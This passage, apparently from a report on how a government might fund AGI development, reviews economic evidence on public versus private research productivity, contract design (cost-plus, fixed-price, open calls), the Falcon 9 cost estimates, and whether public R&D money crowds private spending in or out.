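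The $3.5 million figure has a different problem. Rothwell and colleagues calculated it by dividing all US research spending since 1975 by the number of patents. The supposed private benchmark therefore includes government spending, such as that of the NIH, the Defense Department and NASA. About 70% of the total came from industry. If companies had produced all the patents, they would have spent about $2.5 million on each, so the correct private figure may well be lower than $3.5 million.

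The table below lists the corrected figures. The agency figures cover 2000 to 2013 and come mostly from *Fueling the US innovation economy* (2015), a press release by the Academy of Radiology Research. The NASA range comes from ITIF.

| Source of the money | Patents per $100 million | Cost per patent |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (part of the NIH) | 24.9 | $4.0 million |
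| National Science Foundation | 10.4 | $9.6 million |
| Department of Energy and NIST | 8.7 | $11.5 million |
| NIH as a whole | 5.9 | $16.9 million |
| Defense Department | 2.5 | $40 million |
| NASA | 2 to 3 | $33 million to $50 million |
| All American research since 1975 | 29 | $3.5 million |

Federal research now looks much more expensive per patent than research in general. But these figures group research by who paid for it, and much of the money went to universities and companies, so they don't measure how productive government laboratories are. They also depend heavily on how the analyst counts patents and spending. Lewin, who was the Academy's president, gave the Senate a figure of 2.5 patents per $100 million for the NIH in 2014, less than half the later 5.9 and the same as the Defense Department's. The lower figure counted training grants as spending and missed patents whose inventors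 had failed to declare their federal funding.

Adjusting for patent quality doesn't settle which kind of research produces more per dollar. Lewin reported that the average NIH patent led to 7.9 later patents, against 1.7 for a private biotechnology patent, and used a private cost of $3.4 million per patent. On these figures, NIH research led to about 20 later patents per $100 million and private research to about 50. The newer count of 5.9 NIH patents per $100 million raises the NIH figure to 47, almost level with private research. Neither comparison is very reliable, because the $3.4 million figure covers all technologies and biotechnology patents may cost far more.

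Mission and secrecy explain a good deal of the gap between agencies. The NIH funds a lot of research meant as a foundation for later discoveries. The Defense Department cannot openly patent classified work. It also spends heavily on developing and testing equipment for its own use, as NASA does on spacecraft. Patents are worth little to such buyers because their main benefit is the right to keep competitors out of a market. A successful fighter aircraft or space telescope might cost billions of dollars and produce very few patents.

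The subject of research affects how many patents each dollar produces, even when the funder is the same. Virginia Tech's *Researchers find institutions with strong engineering operations are more efficient in producing patents* (2023) compares American institutions that each had more than $40 million in NIH funding. Those with strong engineering needed less NIH money per patent. The imaging institute probably leads the table for the same reason, since a new scanner is easier to patent than a finding about how cells age.

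*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses a better way to measure what an extra research dollar produces. Quirks in the NIH's rules for ranking grant applications gave some research areas more money than others for reasons close to chance. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents at drug and biotechnology companies, or about $3.7 million of public money per patent. That is more than four times as many patents per dollar as the direct count of 5.9 per $100 million, mainly because it includes patents from companies that built on the research. The companies also spent their own money to get those patents, so the full cost per patent is higher.

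### Public and private spending per drug

Approved drugs look like a better unit of output than patents, because every drug must pass the same regulator, whoever paid for the research. Cleary and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals by the National Institutes of Health vs the Pharmaceutical Industry, 2010-2019*, examined 356 drugs approved in the United States. NIH-funded research costing a total of $187 billion had contributed to 354 of them. They concluded that the NIH had spent at least as much per approved drug as industry.

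The dispute is over what to include in each total. Most of the NIH money went to basic research on the drugs' biological targets, the molecules the drugs act on. This research averaged $1.34 billion per target, while NIH research on the drugs themselves averaged $52 million per drug. Work on one target can support many drugs, as well as diagnostic tests and further science. If four drugs share a target that cost $1.34 billion to understand, the basic research comes to $336 million per drug, but charging the full amount to each drug makes that figure four times as high. Scientists would also have done much of this research even if no drug had followed.

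Industry's total mostly covers the later work of finding a compound, testing it in patients and getting it approved. Analysts can reasonably differ on how much failed research to add to the cost of each success and how much to charge for tying up money for a decade or more, and these choices can change the total by a large amount.

Even perfect accounts would not show whether the NIH or companies were more productive, because they did different jobs on the same drugs. If the NIH spends $500 million on the biology behind a drug and a company spends $1 billion on developing it, the drug cost $1.5 billion, and the NIH's smaller share does not mean it was more productive. The study is strong evidence that the drug industry relies on public science, but it provides almost no evidence about who would do the same work more cheaply.

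### State-owned and private firms in China

China allows a closer comparison because state-owned and private companies there often work in the same industries and apply to the same patent office. Wei, Xie and Zhang (2017), in *From "Made in China" to "Innovated in China"*, found that state-owned firms received more government subsidies, but that private firms' patents responded more strongly to research spending, as measured by elasticity.

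This points towards private ownership, with some reservations. A higher elasticity does not by itself mean more patents from each extra yuan. State-owned firms are also more common in heavy industry, and some have duties such as protecting jobs. Chinese local governments have paid firms to file patents, which encouraged weak applications, so differences in patent counts may partly reflect which firms pursued these payments most.

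Following the same firms through a change of owner removes some of these problems. Fang, Lerner and Wu (2017), in *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation*, found that innovation at Chinese state-owned firms rose after privatisation, and rose more in cities that protected intellectual property well. Governments do not choose firms for privatisation at random, so part of the rise might have happened anyway. The study is still better evidence on ownership than any ratio of patents to dollars for an American agency, and it favours private firms. But it covers companies selling ordinary products, whose state owners often had goals other than innovation, so a government laboratory with one urgent technical goal may behave differently.

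## Judging research done by companies under government contract

A government that wanted AGI could hire a private lab instead of building its own. How well this would work depends a good deal on the contract. The regressions that found no return on federal contract research measured what the work earned the contractor, so they can't show what the government got for its money. Better evidence comes from what happens to companies after they win a contract, an Air Force programme that tried two ways of asking for research, and the cost of a rocket that NASA helped pay for on unusual terms.

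### What a contract changes

The contract's terms determine who pays when research costs more than expected. Suppose a company expects a project to cost $100 million, and the government agrees to a profit of $8 million. If the project costs $130 million under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, the government pays $138 million and the company still earns its $8 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the company would lose $22 million. If it finished the job for $80 million, it would earn $28 million under the fixed price and $8 million under cost-plus. The company therefore has a strong reason to save money under a fixed price and almost none under cost-plus.

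Governments still use cost-plus contracts for a lot of research because nobody knows in advance what the work will cost. A company that has to quote a fixed price for something new will either refuse or add a large margin for risk. A fixed price also rewards the company for skimping on anything the contract doesn't mention.

Ownership often differs too. The NASA cost analyst Zapata explains in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* that hardware from a cost-plus contract becomes government property, while in NASA's commercial partnerships the agency buys a service and the company keeps the rocket. The company can then sell launches to other customers, so it has a reason to make the rocket cheap and widely useful.

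The government can specify the problem in detail or let the company define it. A detailed specification makes the result easier to check, but officials can only write a good one if they know what is technically possible, and in research they often don't.

For many contractors, the largest reward comes later, when the government orders the product in quantity. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* uses stock-market reactions to value all the federal research contracts that listed American companies won from 1984 to 2015. On average, a contract was worth 19 times as much to the company as the most it could earn from the contract itself. The gains were very uneven, and only 7.5% of the companies ever won a contract in the top quarter. The gains were associated with later production contracts only where the government awarded those contracts without competition. A company may therefore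 work hard on a cost-plus contract to win the production order, even though it has little reason to keep the research cheap.

### When to make and when to buy

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a theory of when a government should employ people to provide a service and when it should hire a company. Its main example is prisons, but the argument applies to anything that is hard to describe fully in a contract, including research.

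In the model, whoever runs the service can put effort into cutting costs (e) and into improving quality (i), with both efforts measured in money. Cost-cutting saves c(e) but also does hidden damage to quality, b(e), which the contract cannot rule out. Improvements are worth β(i) to the government. The total gain is:

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A company under contract can cut costs without asking anyone, so it keeps all of c(e) and ignores b(e). To get paid for an improvement, it has to renegotiate with the government, and in the model they split the gain equally. The company therefore maximises:

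c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

A government manager needs approval for both kinds of change. The government could also replace the manager and still get part of the benefit. Let λ be the share of the benefit, between 0 and 1, that depends on this particular manager. The manager can bargain only over that share and gets half of it, and so maximises:

(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Suppose an improvement to a satellite is worth $10 million to the government and takes $3 million of effort. The company would get $5 million for the improvement, so it would go ahead. If λ is one half, the manager would get only $2.5 million and would not. Now suppose skipping tests would save $10 million but cost the government $15 million in expected failures. The company would skip the tests unless the contract required them, while the manager would have to ask the government, which would refuse.

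So the theory favours hiring a company when new ideas matter a lot and cost-cutting does little hidden harm, and using government employees when hidden harm is the bigger danger. The purpose of research is to produce new ideas, which favours hiring a company, but poor research can go unnoticed for years. In an AGI contract, safety testing would be an obvious place to skimp, because it is expensive, slows the project down and is hard to specify in advance. A cost-plus contract would reduce this temptation by removing most of the profit from cutting costs.

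In the model, managers respond only to money. Scientists in government laboratories may also work for reputation or because they believe in the mission, which would weaken the case for contracting.

### Companies before and after their first contract

*The Impact of Federal R&D Contracts on Firms’ R&D Productivity* (Knott, Josephson and Lee, 2025) tests whether contracts make companies better at research. It uses data from 2001 onwards on listed American companies that did research and had at least one patent.

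Knott and colleagues measured productivity using stock prices. A company's share price often moves when the patent office announces that it has granted the company a patent. They added up the value of these movements over a year and divided it by the company's research spending in the previous year, including any federal contracts. The average was about $3 of market value per research dollar. This measure avoids the main problem with the older regressions because it doesn't depend on what the government paid for the work. However, it leaves out years in which a company's research produced no patents.

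Knott and colleagues then ran an event study, which lines companies up by the year each won its first federal research contract. It compares the change in their productivity after that year with the change at companies that had not won one. Comparing changes removes any fixed advantage that contractors had from the start. They excluded companies that already had a contract in 2001, because the data could not show what those companies were like before their first contract.

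Productivity rose after the first contract and kept rising until year 15, when it peaked at $5.40 per research dollar above that of the comparison companies. In a simpler regression, which also compares each company with itself, the average gain is $0.76, or about a quarter of the usual level. The standard error is 0.41, so the gain falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The growth over time is also uncertain, because only companies that won their first contract by about 2005 had 15 years of data, and those companies may have been unusual.

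The two groups showed no clear difference before the first contract, as an event study requires. But the margin of error on this check is too wide to rule out a difference as large as the average gain.

Companies that received a larger share of their research money from the federal government tended to be less productive. The estimate implies that a company that went from no federal research funding to half would lose about $0.26 of market value per research dollar. So the gain seems to come from having a contract, and more contract money does not add to it.

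The contracts were also small. Contractors in the sample spent an average of $302 million a year on research, while their federal contracts came to $1.9 million, less than 1% as much. It is hard to see how so little money could make a whole research budget a quarter more productive. Knott and colleagues suggest that contracts push companies in new directions, citing iRobot, which developed bomb-disposal robots and then used the technology in the Roomba vacuum cleaner. After a first contract, companies' patents did move further into new technical fields, although neither the number of patents nor the citations to them rose significantly. Contracts must sometimes help in this way, but a company may also win its first contract because its research is already going well. In that case, the gain would have come even without the contract.

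Knott and colleagues estimate that economic growth from research would have been 20% higher each year if the government had kept contracting at its 1960s level. This estimate goes well beyond their evidence, since larger contracts did not bring larger gains. The study is also a poor guide to an AGI lab that did most of its work for the state. If anything, its result for the federal share counts mildly against such a lab.

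#### Patents per dollar

Patent counts seem to reverse the ranking, but the ratios that show this contain a mistake. Knott and colleagues report that in 2010 contractors had 0.40 patents per million dollars of research, against 0.54 for companies with no federal contracts. Both ratios divide the average number of patents among companies that had any by the average research budget of all companies, including those with none.

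The averages and company counts in the same study allow a better calculation, assuming that companies with no recorded patents had none:

| 2010 | Contractors | Companies without federal contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | about 4,800 | about 8,700 |
| Research spending | $24.5 billion | $72.3 billion |
| Patents per $1 million | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Contractors now rank higher. Over the whole period, the two groups have almost the same number of patents per million dollars, at about 0.11 and 0.10. The ranking therefore depends on the measure and the year, and patents per dollar give no good reason to think contractors are worse at research.

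#### The 2011 budget cuts

Contractors might look productive only because investors expect the government to buy whatever they develop. A radar patent is worth more to a company that will probably get the production order. Knott and colleagues tested this with the Budget Control Act of 2011, which forced large cuts in federal spending from 2013. The share of companies with a federal research contract fell from 22% to 12%. If expected orders explained the result, the gain from contracting should have shrunk, but it rose from an average of $0.80 before 2011 to $2.11 afterwards.

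This check is weaker than it looks. The estimated gain grows with the number of years since a company's first contract, and that number was higher among contractors after 2011 than before, so the average gain would probably have risen even without the cuts. Companies that kept their contracts also received about as many as before, of about the same value, so their hopes of later orders may hardly have changed.

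The more general problem is selection, because officials choose the contractors and companies choose whether to bid. If a breakthrough attracts both officials and investors to a company, an event study will attribute the rise in the company's value to the contract. A better test would compare winning bidders with equally good losing bidders.

### Open calls and detailed specifications

The US Air Force came close to providing such a test through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small companies for early-stage research. Traditionally, the Air Force described exactly what it wanted, such as a durable replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open calls, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

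Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. In both, several evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the budget determined how many proposals won. Companies just above the cutoff should be about as good as those just below it, so later differences between them should come mostly from the award. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards.

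The table shows how winning changed a company's chances of each outcome by early 2023, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Open call | Detailed specification |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contract outside the programme | +11.4 | −8.6 (not significant) |
| Venture capital investment | about +12 | No significant effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 | Negative (weakly significant) |
| At least one highly original patent | +7 | No significant effect |
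| Another award from the same programme | No significant effect | Positive (weakly significant) |

The open awards achieved more with less money. They paid about $50,000 for three months of work, while the awards with a detailed specification paid $150,000 for nine months. The main visible effect of the detailed awards was to help companies win more of them, and some companies seem to have made a living from them.

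Open calls attracted younger companies and more from places like Silicon Valley, but Howell and colleagues give good reasons to think these differences explain only part of the results. The results barely changed after adjusting for company age, size and technology. Among the detailed calls, the less specific ones led to more patents. For 507 companies that had applied to both kinds of call, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later Defense Department contract by 15.1 percentage points, though the advantage in venture capital was no longer significant. In a worst-case calculation, hidden differences between applicants could account for about half of the open calls' advantage in later contracts and venture capital.

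This is the strongest evidence in the section that the form of a contract matters, though the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The study counts any later contract the company won as military adoption, even if it was for a different technology. A $50,000 award can't pay for much research, so it probably helped companies mainly by leading them to a military customer, which made it easier to raise money from investors. Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, won its first government contract through an open call in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. But it already had venture capital, so the award can't be the only reason for its success.

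Open calls work well when companies know about useful technologies that the government has not thought of. With AGI, the government would already know what it wanted, and few companies could build it. The closest equivalent to an open call would be to set the goal and let the lab choose the technical approach.

Large defence contractors have a worse record. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* compares the six largest, including the companies they bought, with similar companies outside defence. In 1976 the defence companies were about 15% ahead in patents weighted by citations. By 2019 they were 15% behind, or 40% behind excluding self-citations. According to Knott and colleagues, the number of main contractors fell over the same period from about 25 to 4, after the Pentagon asked them to consolidate in the 1990s. Weaker competition is a plausible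 cause of the decline, but the patent data cannot separate it from other possible causes, such as the rise of commercial software companies that avoided defence work.

### What Falcon 9 cost, and why

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket is the best-known example in favour of changing how governments buy research. It came out of Commercial Orbital Transportation Services, a NASA programme that ran from 2006 to 2013 and helped companies develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. According to Hackler's *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (2014), the companies set their own technical requirements, and NASA paid them agreed amounts as they reached milestones. The programme office had at most 14 NASA employees, whereas a traditional programme would have had hundreds monitoring the work.

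The companies also had to invest their own money. By Zapata's figures, NASA paid SpaceX $396 million towards the Falcon 9 rocket and its Dragon capsule, and SpaceX put in $454 million. In December 2008, before the rocket had flown, NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo deliveries.

In an account published by SpaceNews, SpaceX says it took Falcon 9 from a blank sheet to its first launch in four years and seven months, for just over $300 million. SpaceX had also spent about $90 million on Falcon 1, a smaller rocket that contributed some of the technology. NASA verified both costs, which total about $390 million.

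NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives estimates of what the same rocket would have cost under different arrangements. They come from a model that predicts the cost of a new spacecraft from the costs of past NASA and Air Force projects. NASA made its first estimates in 2010, then visited SpaceX and revised them:

| Estimate | Cost (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|
| First estimate, NASA's usual methods, cost-plus | $3,977 million |
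| First estimate, more commercial methods, cost-plus | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus | $1,383 million |
| Revised estimate, fixed price | $443 million |
| What SpaceX spent | about $390 million |

The famous claim that SpaceX built the rocket for a tenth of what NASA would have spent is based on the $3,977 million figure, which Zapata still used in a chart covering data up to 2017. But the first estimates relied on faulty data. They counted the weight of some structures as electronics, for example, and missed how much SpaceX had reused from Falcon 1 or bought off the shelf.

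The revised cost-plus figure of $1,383 million seems to be the better estimate of NASA's usual methods. It assumes government oversight, changing requirements and a less efficient team. *NASA Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM)* (McAfee, Culver and Naderi, 2011) gives an estimate for a traditional NASA approach that is roughly three times the commercial one, which fits the figures of $1,383 million and $443 million. If so, NASA's methods would have cost about three and a half times what SpaceX spent.

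The total gap between $3,977 million and $390 million then breaks down as follows:

| Reason for the difference | Amount | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of the first estimate | $2,594 million | 72% |
| Fee, programme support and contingency, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out | $483 million | 13% |
| Cheaper development and production under the fixed-price assumptions | $457 million | 13% |
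| Difference between the fixed-price estimate and actual spending | $53 million | 1% |

#### How much to credit to the contract

In this comparison, the form of the contract could account for at most $940 million, the difference between the two revised estimates. That is about a quarter of the famous gap. The true figure is probably lower, because roughly half of the $940 million consists of items that the fixed-price estimate leaves out. One of them is $285 million for contingencies. A fixed price moves the risk of unexpected costs from the government to the company but doesn't remove it.

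The other $457 million depends on six assumptions, which NASA lists in order of importance: less government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management, disciplined early planning and a fixed funding commitment. Oversight and funding are part of the contract, but an efficient team may be a feature of SpaceX itself. SpaceX attributed its low costs to a small workforce, modest infrastructure and doing most of the work in-house, since it estimated that each dollar of outside work actually cost $3 to $5. It had good reason to work this way because it was spending its own money, but other companies with the same reason might not have managed it.

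A narrower requirement explains little of the gap. All the estimates are for Falcon 9, with almost identical weights for its two stages, so none of the difference comes from SpaceX building a simpler rocket than NASA would have ordered. Stable requirements account for some of the $457 million, but NASA does not say how much. If NASA had designed its own rocket and made it larger or more complex, the extra cost would be in addition to these estimates.

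Earlier public research probably explains little of the gap either, because a traditional NASA contractor could have used it too. It explains much more about why $390 million was enough to build a rocket at all. SpaceX had half a century of publicly funded rocketry to draw on and direct help from NASA. Hackler reports that more than 100 specialists in over 30 technical fields advised the companies in the programme. SpaceX's spending does not include the cost of developing that expertise. So Falcon 9 is evidence that a company can build efficiently on public knowledge, but it doesn't show that private money could have replaced the earlier public research.

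Even the smaller gap depends on the model. Its data came from 149 past missions, none of which was a commercial project, according to McAfee and colleagues. NASA's analysts assumed that a fixed price makes a team more efficient, rather than finding it in the data. They also revised the estimates after visiting SpaceX, so the close match between $443 million and what SpaceX spent is weak evidence that the model was right.

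Other companies did worse on similar terms. NASA chose Rocketplane Kistler for the cargo programme alongside SpaceX in 2006, and dropped it the next year because the company could not raise enough private money. In the 1990s NASA also let companies propose their own designs for a reusable spaceplane, the X-33, and the project ended in 2001 without a working vehicle. A fair estimate of what such partnerships cost would include these failures as well as Falcon 9.

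The cargo programme's budget was less fixed than its contracts suggest. It started at $500 million. By 2011 NASA had retired the Space Shuttle and depended on the new spacecraft, and Congress approved another $300 million to reduce the risk of delay. A government that depended on a single AGI lab would find it just as hard to refuse more money.

For flights with astronauts, NASA kept the partnerships but in 2012 also went back to traditional contracts, worth about $10 million to each of three companies, so that it could oversee safety more closely. Under the make-or-buy theory, this would be the right choice, because a company that cut costs at the expense of safety on a crewed spacecraft could kill people.

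## Testing whether public money adds to private research or displaces it

NASA and SpaceX shared the cost of developing Falcon 9, but the accounts don't show how much SpaceX would have spent without NASA. The public money added no research if SpaceX would have paid for everything itself, but if SpaceX would otherwise have dropped the project, the public money also led SpaceX to spend its own share. Every study of crowding in and crowding out has to estimate what firms would have spent without public money.

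A government that spends an extra $10 billion on a state project gets $10 billion more research only if companies keep their own spending the same and the price of research doesn't rise.

### How public money can change a company's budget

In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (1999), David, Hall and Toole use a simple model of how a company sets its research budget. The company ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them until the next one would earn less than the cost of capital.

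Suppose a battery company has four possible projects that cost $1 million each. It expects returns of 30%, 20%, 12% and 8%, and its capital costs 10%, so it funds the first three. If the government pays for the 20% project, the company has nothing else worth funding, so its own spending falls by $1 million and total research stays the same. If the government pays for the 8% project instead, the company's spending doesn't change and total research rises by $1 million. If the government pays for a test rig that lifts the return on the 8% project to 11%, the company funds that project too, and its own spending rises.

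So a government adds most when it funds projects that companies would turn down. David and colleagues point out that agencies under pressure to show successes may instead pick projects with high private returns.

Public money can also work through expected orders, through investors, through rival companies and through the pay of scientists. Different evidence is needed to detect each of these:

| What happens | Effect on private research | Evidence that can isolate it |
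|---|---|---|
| The company uses public money for work it would have paid for | Falls | Comparing companies that won funding with similar ones that didn't |
| Public work pays for equipment or skills that other projects can use | Rises | Following the same company for years after an award |
| A contract suggests that a large order will follow | Rises | Comparing competitive contracts with uncontested ones |
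| An award makes it easier to raise capital | Rises | Studying young companies that are short of cash |
| Other companies learn from the work, or give up the field to the winner | Rises or falls | Comparing estimates for companies with estimates for whole industries |
| Public demand raises scientists' pay | Falls, though spending may rise | Data on pay and staff numbers |

Most studies measure the combined result of several of these effects, which is one reason why their answers differ so much.

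### Contracts and the competition to win them

Levy and Terleckyj's *Effects of Government R&D on Private R&D Investment and Productivity* (1983) gives one of the best-known early estimates. Using American totals for 1949 to 1981, they found that each $1.00 of government research contracts in industry raised private research spending by 27 cents. There were weaker signs that research in government laboratories and universities also raised private spending. But when the government reimbursed contractors for research overheads, companies spent less of their own money, which looks like simple replacement.

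The 27-cent estimate is fragile. It rests on 33 years of data from one economy, in which public and private research both changed slowly and both responded to events such as the business cycle. A new technology could also attract government and company money at the same time, without either causing the other. The estimate is in dollars, so it would count a pay rise for the same scientists as extra research. Economists have since used unexpected changes in congressional appropriations to get a cleaner test on national data.

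Company data gave less favourable results. In a 1984 study described by David and colleagues, Lichtenberg looked at American companies in 1967, 1972 and 1977. Companies with more federal research money generally spent more of their own as well. But when Lichtenberg looked at changes within each company, those whose federal funding rose tended to cut their own spending relative to sales. The first pattern probably arose because some companies are good at research and so do a lot of it, both for the government and for themselves. Industry-level data also showed displacement, with each extra federal dollar reducing private research by about 8 cents. Accounting errors could explain part of these negative results, because a dollar wrongly recorded as federal is missing from the company's own total.

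#### Spending to win the order

Lichtenberg (1986), in *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts*, then asked why contractors spend their own money on military research when the government could pay them for it. The proposed answer, developed into a journal article in 1988, is that the government often doesn't know which company is best able to do a job, so it holds a design competition in which companies show their ability by investing in a good proposal. The proposal is informative only if the company bears part of the cost, since a weak company would otherwise have no reason to invest less than a strong one.

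These competitions were expensive. Three or four companies usually submitted proposals, and a typical proposal was 23,000 to 38,000 pages long. In the 1960s, Lockheed had more than 1,000 employees working on its proposal for the C-5A transport aircraft.

Lichtenberg tested the idea on 187 companies from 1979 to 1984, again looking at changes within each company. The first column below gives a direct estimate of how private research changed with sales of each kind. This estimate could be misleading because good research may itself win contracts. The second column addresses this by using total government purchases, from all companies, of the kinds of product that each company had ever sold to the government.

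| Type of sale | Private research per extra dollar of sales, direct estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| To customers other than the government | 2.3 cents | 2.3 cents |
| To the government, all kinds | 5.2 cents | 9.8 cents |
| Competitive government contracts | 14.8 cents | 41.7 cents |
| Other government contracts | 3.7 cents | 4.7 cents (not significant) |
| Competitive research contracts | 48.0 cents | 149.8 cents (not significant) |
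| Other research contracts | −20.4 cents | −45.2 cents (not significant) |

This is some of the best evidence for separating the effects of a contract. Companies spent their own money when they had to compete, and appear to have spent less of it when the government gave them research work without competition. But the corrected estimates for the two kinds of research contract are very imprecise, so the evidence that public money displaces private research comes mainly from the direct estimate. The results also fit the high value companies place on research contracts that may lead to uncontested production orders.

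Lichtenberg calculated that federal purchases accounted for about 30% of private industrial research in 1984. That is probably too high as a measure of crowding in, because it counts all the research related to federal sales as additional. Without those sales, the companies might have sold something else and spent 2.3 cents of each dollar from it on research. Counting only the 7.5-cent difference between research spending per dollar of federal sales and per dollar of other sales lowers the sample's 1984 figure from $8.4 billion to $6.4 billion.

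It is also doubtful how much useful research this money bought. If four companies each spend $50 million on rival designs for one aircraft, private research rises by $200 million, but three of the designs lose. Taxpayers may also bear some of the cost. Lichtenberg later estimated that the Defense Department's rules on allowable costs gave contractors a much larger long-run subsidy for their own research than the 1981 research tax credit did.

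### What the count of studies can tell us

By the end of the 1990s the results pointed in both directions. David and colleagues collected 33 of them and counted how many found that public money displaced private money on balance:

| Level of the study | Country | Results | Finding displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or smaller unit | United States | 12 | 7 |
| Company or smaller unit | Elsewhere | 7 | 2 |
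| Industry or whole economy | United States | 9 | 2 |
| Industry or whole economy | Elsewhere | 5 | 0 |
| All | All | 33 | 11 |

Several of the other 22 results showed no clear effect either way, so not all of them are evidence of crowding in. A count also gives a study of 15 industries the same weight as one of several hundred companies. David and colleagues warn against treating the tally as an answer, and doubt that a single answer exists for programmes as different as missile contracts and small grants.

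Nearly half the studies of companies found that public money displaced private research, compared with one in seven studies of industries and economies. Spillovers are one possible reason, since an industry total includes companies that learned from another company's contract. But two sources of error would produce the same pattern. New scientific opportunities attract public and private money to the same industries, and higher pay for scientists raises spending without adding research. The industry and economy studies are therefore less reliable than their near unanimity suggests.

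Several studies show that the effect of public money depends heavily on the terms on which it is given. Klette and Moen studied Norwegian grants that required companies to pay half the cost of a project. Companies took their half from their normal research budgets, so the grants neither displaced private money nor brought out more of it at the time, although research seemed to stay higher afterwards. Mansfield and Switzer interviewed executives at 25 American companies in energy research, and the answers suggested that companies respond more to cuts in federal money than to increases. An extra federal dollar led companies to add 6 cents of their own over two years, while losing a dollar led them to cut 25 cents of their own spending over the same period and another 19 cents in the third year.

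Displacement isn't always wasteful either. Irwin and Klenow found that American chipmakers spent less on research after joining a government-supported consortium, and suggested that membership had kept the firms from duplicating one another's work. Such a fall in private spending could leave an industry with the same knowledge at lower cost.

#### Small-business grants

Wallsten (2000) makes the strongest claim of displacement in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, a study of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which the Air Force later used for its open calls. Companies that already did more research won more grants, so a simple comparison would have made the programme look successful. Wallsten corrected for this by using the total budget of the awards each company could have competed for, because a larger budget raises a company's chance of winning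 but shouldn't otherwise affect its research plans.

After this correction, Wallsten found that grants displaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar and had no effect on employment. A $500,000 grant would therefore leave a company's total research spending unchanged.

However, the result covers only 81 of the 481 companies in Wallsten's data, because only those with publicly traded shares reported their research spending. Small companies that can sell shares to the public are probably the least short of money, and so the most likely to have done the research without a grant. The correction is also open to question, because agencies may offer larger budgets in fields where the prospects are changing.

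The explanation is still plausible. Wallsten argues in *The R&D Boondoggle* that programme managers should earn credit for choosing projects that benefit society but that companies would not fund. Those projects are very hard to identify, while commercial successes are easy to see, so a manager who wants successes will tend to support companies that would have succeeded anyway. The Air Force's open calls do not fit this account, but its detailed calls partly do, since their awards brought no clear gain in venture capital or patents.

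Studies published since 2000 have generally reported more favourable results for subsidies. A 2016 meta-analysis by Dimos and Pugh, which pooled estimates from many company-level studies, rejected the idea that subsidies displace private research on average, but found no evidence that they substantially increase it. This implies that a typical grant raises total research spending by roughly the amount of the grant. However, this average combines very different programmes and is a poor guide to the effects of large contracts.

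### Using defence budgets to find cause and effect

The main difficulty is that governments choose whom to fund. Even if public money has no effect on private research, it will seem to increase it when governments favour strong industries and reduce it when they favour struggling ones. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) try to avoid this bias with an instrumental variable, something that changes public funding for reasons unrelated to what companies were planning to spend. Their instrument comes from national defence budgets, which respond to wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government.

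A defence build-up affects some industries far more than others. Suppose aerospace normally receives 30% of defence research money and textiles 1%. If a country raises its defence research budget by $1 billion, the predicted increase is $300 million for aerospace and $10 million for textiles. Economists use these predictions in place of the actual grants, which ministers may have steered towards favoured companies, and check whether private research grows more where the predicted increase is larger.

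The data cover 26 industries in 26 wealthy countries from 1987 to 2009. On average, 10% more public research money in an industry led to 5% to 6% more private research there the following year. In the longer working-paper version, Moretti and colleagues prefer an elasticity of 0.518, with a standard error of 0.204. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.92. These figures make complete displacement very unlikely, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

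"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" also follows more than 12,000 French companies between 1980 and 2015. These data show which companies received public money, so each company can be compared with itself over time. The elasticity of private research spending with respect to public funding was 0.119 (standard error 0.069), which works out at €0.85 of private research for each extra public euro. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about €1.80, so the French data alone do not quite establish, at the usual 5% significance level, that public money adds to private research.

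#### Where the method could fail

The instrument works only if defence budgets affect private research through public research money alone. But a company that sees a war coming may do more research because it expects the government to buy more aircraft. This would be the effect Lichtenberg found in design competitions. Moretti and colleagues tested for it and found that defence purchases and military wages, excluding research, did not predict private research. Allowing for total military spending also made little difference. These checks make the objection less serious, though they can't rule out an effect from expectations about particular weapons that don't show up in the total.

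Another weakness is that Moretti and colleagues based their predictions for every country on how the United States and France divided defence research among industries, because most countries don't publish that breakdown. If American aerospace received a growing share because the technology was advancing everywhere, the predictions would reflect that advance. But the model controls for changes that affect an industry equally in all countries, and leaving out the United States, France or both gave similar results.

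The most serious problem is probably that much of the instrument's variation comes from changes that affect a whole country in a given year. A new government that raises defence spending may also cut company taxes or change its science policy. The usual safeguard is to compare industries only within the same country and year, but the instrument is then too weak to give a reliable answer. Moretti and colleagues instead added controls for tax credits, business taxes and the politics of the government, and the estimate stayed close to 0.5. When they allowed each country's trend to curve over time, the estimate rose to 0.78, so it is fairly sensitive to assumptions about national trends.

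The corrected estimates are about three times as large as the uncorrected ones. Governments may direct money to struggling industries, which would hide some of the benefit in a simple comparison. Errors in the funding data would also hide some of it. Alternatively, defence money may prompt more private research than other public money does, in which case the corrected estimates would not apply to civilian programmes.

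"Public research" here means government-funded work inside companies. When Moretti and colleagues added public funding for universities and government laboratories to their analysis, they found that it had no significant effect on company spending. The study is therefore good evidence about hiring private labs, but very little evidence about building a state laboratory.

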